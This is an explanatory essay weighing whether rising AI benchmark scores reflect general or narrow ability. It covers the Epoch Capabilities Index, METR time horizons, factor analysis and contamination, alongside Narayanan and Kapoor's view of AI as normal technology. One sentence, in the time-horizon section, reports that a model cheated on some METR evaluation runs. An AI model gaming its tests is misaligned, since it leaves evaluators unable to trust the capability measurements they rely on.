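# Is AI Progressing Toward General Intelligence? Benchmark Gains, Uneven Abilities and the "Normal Technology" View

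## The two questions in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Researchers, economists and the companies that build AI disagree about whether current systems are approaching it. The systems score higher on almost every test each year. These gains could reflect growing ability that carries over to new tasks (the general reading) or mostly training aimed at tasks like those in the tests (the narrow reading).

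A separate dispute is about how capable AI will affect the world, and how soon. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave one influential answer in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology whose effects will arrive over decades and stay under human direction. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. This normal technology view is compatible with either reading of the test scores, and treating it as a claim about the scores causes a good deal of confusion.

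### Models, agents, benchmarks and harnesses

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. A program that predicts well enough can also answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, that works through many steps toward a goal. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can run as an agent. OpenAI says that once it has a goal, it can fill out forms, update records and install software largely on its own, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

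A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Models take these tests through a harness, the software that manages their tools, memory and attempts, and changing the harness can change the score substantially. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an agent into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another. The higher-scoring harness let Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The standard harness, which the organisers use to compare companies' models on equal terms, cleared that reasoning after every move.

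### The chess precedent

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recounts that in 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted machines that would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke. Researchers instead built specialized systems. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but its skill at chess didn't help with any of the tasks Minsky had listed. AlphaGo and AlphaFold later surpassed people at the board game Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that each was superhuman in a single domain. Chess had once seemed to require general intelligence, but after these results, a high score on a hard task was no longer good evidence of broad ability.

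Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, treats the level of intelligence and its generality as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, thinks predicting the next word is a special training task because doing it well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so users can ask the model for an open-ended range of things. He considers the early language models to be AGI already. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the idea of AGI long before the companies did, objects that a truly intelligent system would learn more from far less text. Agüera y Arcas makes a good case that the models can be used broadly, but he doesn't show that a gain on one kind of task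 brings gains on others, which would have to be true for rising benchmark scores to indicate progress in general intelligence.

### Generality and speed

The dispute involves two questions: whether AI capabilities are becoming general, and how fast they change the economy and society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the human authors checked, separates these questions by distinguishing three moments: when a capability first exists, when companies build it into widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity or labour markets. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different events.

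Descriptions of the debate tend to combine the answers to the two questions. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) sorts people into "transformationalists", who think AI development could soon achieve AGI and thereby alter society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. The question of speed enters these definitions only through their word "thereby" and the "will" in "can or will". Fisher and Severini also argue that the dispute rests more on beliefs about the history of technology than on technical knowledge. That seems right for speed but less so for generality, where experiments can help.

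Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's impacts to come slowly, and their argument does not depend on whether AI is becoming general. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say they predict slow timelines "not because capabilities will hit a wall" but because impacts would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. They wrote that many people's disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, was no reason to move toward their view, just as a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to move away from it. Their argument rests on a long causal chain from invention through products to adoption, with delays at each stage and many points where people can intervene.

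Narayanan and Kapoor also hold opinions about capability. For instance, they doubt that AI will meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, and they think the field is nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. They maintain that their claim of slow impact does not depend on either opinion. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives.

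### Four combinations of answers

The best-known position is that AI capabilities are becoming general and that change will be fast. Sarma and colleagues associate it with *AI 2027* and Dario Amodei. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Proponents of this position expect current methods, with incremental improvements, to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, and they think AI will probably spread rapidly through the economy.

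One can also consistently expect both general capabilities and slow change. Sarma and colleagues call people who stress slow change "economic skeptics", cite Narayanan and Kapoor as the example, and note that someone can expect the technology to arrive soon but spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor commit themselves only to the claim that change will be slow.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubt that current methods will produce general intelligence. LeCun argues that language models lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. Marcus is more sceptical, and doubts how far deep learning, the technique behind these models, can go. Both are usually grouped with those who expect slow change, but their view implies slow change only if large economic effects require general AI.

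That assumption fails if narrow capabilities can transform an economy quickly, and this fourth combination has the fewest declared supporters. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, come closest to describing it. They estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The mental work that today's models can do would become a cheap commodity, which would affect jobs and the economy even without further breakthroughs in capabilities. They call this scenario "Cognitive Industrialization" and consider some degree of it highly plausible, though they do not predict that capabilities will stall. Falling prices are only part of diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through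 an economy and the reorganisation of work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection to figures on how many people can use a chatbot.

The two questions are partly linked. People who expect rapid diffusion argue that sufficiently capable systems could adapt to each organisation and solve the problems of their own deployment. If so, AI that was general enough would also spread quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design cannot remove the main barriers, such as regulation and slow-moving institutions, because they lie outside the technology. Present adoption figures cannot settle the disagreement, because it concerns systems well beyond those in use.

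### Two families of definition

At the launch of Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Huang gave no specific definition, and Marcus objected that announcing AGI without one confuses the debate.

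Many definitions of general intelligence belong to one of two families. The first compares AI with human cognition. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. They use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological theory of human abilities, to divide intelligence into ten parts, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each part is worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Researchers often call such uneven abilities "jagged". Hendrycks and colleagues state that they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that their score does not directly predict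 automation.

The other family of definitions measures AGI by economically valuable work. OpenAI's Charter requires an AGI to be highly autonomous and to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) contrasts this with a formulation from Microsoft, in which AI matches human performance at all tasks. The difference between "most" and "all" could alone separate two forecasts by many years. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the best defence of the economic definitions, which is that they measure what society cares about, the effect on work. It also gives the main objection, which is that a system can displace a worker because it is cheap, without matching human thought. The economic definitions therefore mix a claim about capability with the economics of deployment, which confuses the question of generality with the question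 of speed.

Whether Astra is AGI depends on the definition. If open-ended use is enough, as Agüera y Arcas holds, Astra is AGI, and so were much weaker models before it. Under OpenAI's Charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most valuable work, the case is arguable. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. These scores make Brockman's remark understandable, but they cover only selected tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Thompson (2026) quotes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, said before Astra's release that AI could not yet perform any job from 2022 from start to finish.

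Under a cognitive definition, the answer leans toward no. The newest model Hendrycks and colleagues scored was GPT-5, but under their rules a newer model that still could not store new memories would score at most 90%, however well it did office work. Genewein and colleagues, who define AGI as median human level on most cognitive tasks, judge current models superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough".

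Wording affects forecasts just as strongly. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Part of that gap comes from how the survey framed its questions, so it does not measure how long diffusion takes. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, from May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue more radically that crossing an agreed threshold would bring no sudden change in AI's effects, so a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

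### What the evidence could settle

Evidence on generality comes mostly from tests. Trends in benchmark scores can show how fast performance rises and whether the pace has changed, but they cannot settle whether the general or the narrow reading is right, because people on both sides expect scores to keep rising. Audits can lower confidence in a particular score by finding faulty questions, or test answers in a model's training data, though a flawed test does not prove that the model lacks the ability. Unfamiliar problems are more informative. Performance that holds up on tasks unlike anything in training would be evidence against the narrow reading, while performance that stays brittle as models grow would be evidence against the general one. Sarma and colleagues regard designing tests that can make this distinction as a significant unsolved challenge. Trials on realistic work can also show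 whether an ability carries over outside the test format, and how consistently.

The question of speed needs different evidence. The history of electricity and similar technologies offers a precedent if AI resembles them in the respects that slowed them down. Data on adoption, productivity and jobs measure the change directly, but small aggregate effects in early data could mean either that integration is truly slow or that a large transformation is in its first years. Past predictions can help test answers to both questions if they were specific enough to be proved wrong.

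Research by AI systems on AI also bears on both questions, because Narayanan and Kapoor admit that rapid self-improvement is the most serious challenge to their view. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of it at 60% by 2028, according to Thompson. The most direct measure would be the share of AI research that AI systems carry out. But Sarma and colleagues caution that even a steep rise in that share could mean only that the field needs more automation to keep up its present pace. AI companies hold the most informative data.

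## What the trends in test scores show

### How quickly hard benchmarks saturated

In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the new model. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the benchmark saturated, meaning that top scores are so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between models. Epoch had corrected faulty problems and cut the set to 43 in June 2026, so the first and last scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

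Scores have risen more slowly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 questions that specialists wrote on dozens of academic subjects. Leading models scored below 10% when it was released in January 2025. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in tests by the company Artificial Analysis (2026), more than seven points ahead of the next model. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so neither pace is unusual.

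These results count against the view that language models cannot do advanced mathematics. They are weaker evidence of general ability, because mathematics suits current training methods unusually well. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best when software can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics and says it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. Both readings would therefore predict a steep rise on FrontierMath. A stronger case for the general reading would need scores from many kinds of test.

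### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale, because any one benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. The earliest language models would all score zero on FrontierMath, although some were much better than others, and recent models would all get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Epoch uses the paper's method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

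Their method gives each model a capability, C. It gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which depends on how widely the difficulty of its questions varies. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

When a model's capability, C, equals a benchmark's difficulty, D, the expected score is 50%. The expected score approaches 100% as C rises far above D, and 0% as C falls far below D. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so Epoch AI expects such benchmarks to saturate quickly.

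For example, Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 would score 31% and GPT-5 would score 79%. A future model as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above GPT-4 would have a capability of 3.70 and score 97%. The two steps in capability are equal, but the first adds 48 percentage points and the second only 18. Someone who looked only at this benchmark would wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

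Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that made the formula match the scores as closely as possible. The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as enough scores from other models link them. Only the gaps between values are meaningful, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch fixes its published scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

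These are some of the record-setting models on that scale, with the 90% confidence intervals that Epoch AI gives:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

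Epoch lists GPT-6 Astra with a score of 167 as of September 2026. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this feature have improved by about 6 points a year. The method for fitting the scores does not use release dates, so it does not build in the steady rise.

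Ho and colleagues also found that the pace of progress almost doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale. But when they ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI also points to a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in a separate measure by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. That makes a real change in 2024 more likely, though many of the same models contributed to both results.

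Progress may have sped up again since then in models that the public can't use. METR had access to confidential information at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate is based partly on the ECI scores of Anthropic's unreleased models. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

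The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but nobody has shown that the step from 130 to 140 on the ECI is as large an improvement as the step from 150 to 160. The index is therefore good evidence that models keep improving across a wide set of tests, but poor evidence of how much more intelligent they have become.

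### What a general factor can and cannot explain

The formula uses only one number per model, yet it accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. This is only possible because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago. Someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be better than average at arithmetic and puzzles. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that explains such correlations by one or more hidden variables. A hidden variable that influences scores on all the tests is called a general factor. If language models also have a general factor, that is arguably the best statistical evidence for the general reading.

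*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found strong evidence of a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The paper leaves open whether this factor reflects intelligence or something closer to achievement, as when a student does well on an exam because of what she has studied. Many openly available models are modified copies of a few originals, so 591 models provide less independent information than 591 people would.

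Burnell and colleagues (2023) came to a different conclusion in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. Across 29 models and 27 tasks, three factors explained the scores better than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. With only 29 models, it is hard to be sure how many factors there are, but the result is a reason not to treat a single factor as established.

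A more recent analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), uses nearly the same data as the ECI. Burnham applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. Ho and colleagues report that two components explained most of the variance. The first roughly matches their capability score. The second, "Claudiness", reflects a mix of strong coding and weak vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's Claude models.

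A general factor does not explain why the scores are correlated. If children aged four to sixteen are tested on vocabulary, arithmetic and the long jump, all three scores will be strongly correlated because older children do better at each, not because practising the long jump improves arithmetic. Language models differ greatly in scale, which could produce correlations between their scores in the same way. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Ho and colleagues found that capability grows roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

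Shared training targets could produce the same pattern. AI companies follow many of the same benchmarks and want their models to be good at many of the same things. A new model might improve at coding, mathematics and science questions at once because its developers worked on each of them separately.

If training a larger model on more text improves many abilities together, scale is a source of general ability, and the general reading is at least partly right. If developers instead raise each score with its own training data, the correlation between scores is what the narrow reading predicts. Factor analysis of finished models can't distinguish between these explanations. A more informative test would be to give a model extra training in one field and measure whether it improves in fields that the training left out.

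Some scores differ from the ECI formula's predictions in ways that suggest developers do target particular skills separately. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. It is consistent with a large shared component alongside skills that developers can improve separately.

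### Abilities that every model lacks

Factor analysis also misses abilities that no benchmark measures and abilities that all models lack. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't be correlated with scores on other tests, and the test contributes nothing to the general factor.

Hendrycks and colleagues built their cognitive profile from a list of human abilities instead of from existing tests. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, reasoning rose from 0 to 7 out of 10, mathematics from 4 to 10, hearing from 0 to 6 and vision from 0 to 4. Seven of the ten scores rose, which is broader progress than one would expect on the narrow reading. But speed stayed at 3, retrieval of stored knowledge at 4 and long-term memory storage at 0.

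Hendrycks and colleagues argue that strengths in one area can disguise gaps in another. A model with a long context window, which is the text it can take in at once, can process many documents and appear to remember them, but it retains nothing after the session ends. The total score weights each area equally, a choice other researchers could reasonably dispute, so the individual scores are more informative than the total.

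In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, published in Nature in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, draw the much stronger conclusion that current language models are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They consider it unfair to demand perfection or expertise in every field from a machine, since people make foolish mistakes and no one is an expert in everything. People judge one another's intelligence by what they can do across a range of fields and at some depth, and they think language models pass when judged the same way.

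They are right that many objections to AI would also disqualify people. But people can usually learn a skill they lack by practising, and the zero for memory storage suggests that models are much worse at this. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve through repeated attempts. The results suggested that the systems struggle to learn from experience.

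A defender of Chen and colleagues could answer that people with severe amnesia can't form new memories either, yet are still intelligent. That is a fair point about the word "intelligent", but it is less helpful for judging whether ability carries over to new tasks, since a system that doesn't learn from its attempts has to rely on what it could already do. The disagreement is partly about whether general intelligence means having a broad set of skills or being able to gain new ones, and rising benchmark scores mostly measure the skills a system already has.

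### METR's time horizon

The ECI has no natural unit, and METR's time horizon was an attempt to supply one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time that people typically take to complete tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. METR uses human time only as a measure of difficulty and ignores how long the model takes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work for two hours.

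*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR estimates a model's time horizon. METR's task suite, adopted in January 2026, contains 228 tasks, most of them related to software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier. METR recruits software engineers to attempt the tasks, usually about four times per task, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's figure instead. Each AI model then attempts each task repeatedly, and software scores the results.

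METR fits a curve to these results for each model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = A − B × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds by B. The log-odds are zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses zero. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate.

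For example, Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* records a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) on METR's original suite for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The 95% interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes about 3.4 doublings, over which the log-odds of success fall from 1.39 to zero, so B is about 0.41 per doubling. A 99% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of about 4.6, which the curve reaches more than 11 halvings below 289 minutes, giving a 99% horizon of about seven seconds.

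The seven-second figure is an extrapolation. On METR's newer suite, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes. The same arithmetic gives a 99% horizon of about 46 seconds. The new tasks barely changed the 50% figure but made the 99% figure almost seven times as long, so the 99% figure deserves little weight.

Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. This exponential growth and the linear rise of the ECI largely reflect the same progress. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores closely track the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85), so a constant number of ECI points a year corresponds to a constant number of doublings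 a year.

### The 50% bar

Gary Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is too low a standard. Most employers would not accept an assistant who failed at half of their tasks, and people who see a time horizon of several hours may assume that the model can reliably do several hours of work.

One reply is that METR uses 50% success as a measuring point and does not claim that it is good enough for work. Results near the middle of the curve give the most information about where the curve lies. Measuring a 99% horizon would take a great many runs, and the tasks would have to be almost flawless, because even a perfect model would score below 99% if a few tasks in a hundred were broken. The 50% horizon can also show the trend at higher success rates, if all the horizons grow at the same pace.

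That last condition doesn't always hold. Claude Opus 4.6 was released less than three months after Opus 4.5. Metavert's figures give it a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, more than double that of Opus 4.5, and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, only about 40% longer. The intervals around all four estimates are wide and overlap, so this comparison doesn't prove that dependable performance is falling behind. The reply successfully defends METR's method, but Marcus is right that the headline number is a bad guide to how much work one can hand over without checking it.

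### How far the estimates can be trusted

The growth rate seems more robust than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The rerun could not test for one possible bias in the doubling time, which would arise if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger engineers.

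The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. When METR (2026) changed its task suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for the newer GPT-5 rose by 55%. Such changes make the trend steeper, though the new doubling time was still within the old confidence interval.

Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. They fitted a flexible curve to METR's data on 26 models and found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do 3-minute tasks is therefore already close to doing 30-minute ones, and that tenfold increase takes much less improvement than the next, from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result means that equal multiples on METR's chart can represent unequal gains, as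 Lewis would expect. Some of the early increase required little improvement, which makes the later increases, where difficulty rises more steadily, if anything more impressive.

METR's suite also has too few hard tasks for the newest models. Cotra, who now works at METR, calls it nearly saturated. It contains few very long tasks, and METR more often has to estimate how long those take humans. Cotra reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In May 2026 METR could report only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Its June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated, and METR did not consider the resulting figures robust.

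In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update based on longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but models are still worse at tasks that require judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the results.

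This pattern supports part of the narrow reading, since models do best on tasks where answers can be checked during training. It doesn't show that judgment has stopped improving, because one round of results can only establish how far behind the models are now. Showing that judgment has stalled would take repeated measurements of the same open-ended tasks.

### From test tasks to real tasks

Most of METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that scores the answer, unlike most office work. When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, it said that AI agents could not reliably handle even relatively low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share the chart as though it showed that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce.

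In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from inside AI companies now contradict extrapolations from METR's chart and the ECI. The best public figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. In October they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which they succeed half the time would therefore be around two to four hours or a little less, compared with at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's suite. The models and the tasks differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but Naam is probably right that METR's numbers greatly overstate what agents can do in ordinary research work.

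His evidence weakens the case that the gains are general less than the headline suggests. In March, OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones, so their success rate on real work at least doubled in seven months. That improvement would be hard to explain if developers had only been training models for the tests. But OpenAI trains its models for coding and research, so these figures can't show whether the gains extend to work they weren't trained for.

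## Audits of the tests themselves

### What a benchmark measures

Language models can pass the bar exam, which US law graduates take before they can practise. In slides about the Knight First Amendment Institute paper, Narayanan objects that lawyers don't spend all day answering bar exam questions. Someone who passes has probably also learned to interview a client and judge which facts matter, because people tend to learn these skills together. A language model can have one of these skills without the others, so the same score is weaker evidence of the other skills in a model than in a person. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures.

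Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well benchmark designers deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for language model benchmarks left 2,189, and a screen by GPT-4o mini left 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those papers and kept 445. For each one, they recorded how it defined the ability it tested, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

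Most of the papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 27% used convenience sampling, or questions that were easy to obtain. For instance, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a benchmark built from it can't predict how a model handles larger numbers. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

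Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, as an example. They consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general. The same questions can support a narrow claim without supporting a broader one, and claims about general intelligence are among the broadest.

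One way to check whether a test measures what it is labeled as measuring is to compare its ranking of models with the rankings from other tests. If reasoning tests measure reasoning and knowledge tests measure knowledge, two reasoning tests should rank models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of them tests of capability and the rest tests of safety. Capability tests with different labels often ranked models as similarly as tests with the same label did. The rankings on BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. A typical BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that reasons poorly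 may pick John without being biased.

Both sides can cite this result. A single general ability that drives most scores would produce it, a possibility Desai and colleagues did not control for. The result also means that a rising score on a "reasoning" benchmark is poor evidence that reasoning in particular has improved.

### Contamination

A model's training data may include a test's problems or their answers. This is called contamination, and it is hard to avoid when both are public. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model has to change a project's code so that a set of hidden tests passes, and the original human fixes have been online for years. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some of these fixes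 from memory. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID number to give details of the problem and its fix, including the line numbers.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects to measure how much memory adds to the score, which a recited fix doesn't show. They reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the part nearest the bug, all without changing what the program did. In one example, the name QuerySet became LedgerSuite. An agent that understands code should cope without the cues it would need to recall the project from memory. The disguise cut the pass rates of four models on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

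To test whether the disguise simply made the code harder to follow, Chen and colleagues also applied it to newer problems, which appeared after the models' release and were unlikely to be in their training data. Pass rates on these problems held up, although the agents needed more steps. Familiarity is therefore the most likely cause of the drop on the older problems. Three of the four models were small and inexpensive, so the drop might be larger or smaller for the strongest models.

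*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment that deliberately contaminated a small model by training it on about 14,000 examples, including three copies of six entire benchmarks. The model averaged 53% on those benchmarks, against 42% for the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61%. A score alone therefore doesn't show whether a gain came from leaked questions or from more training on clean data.

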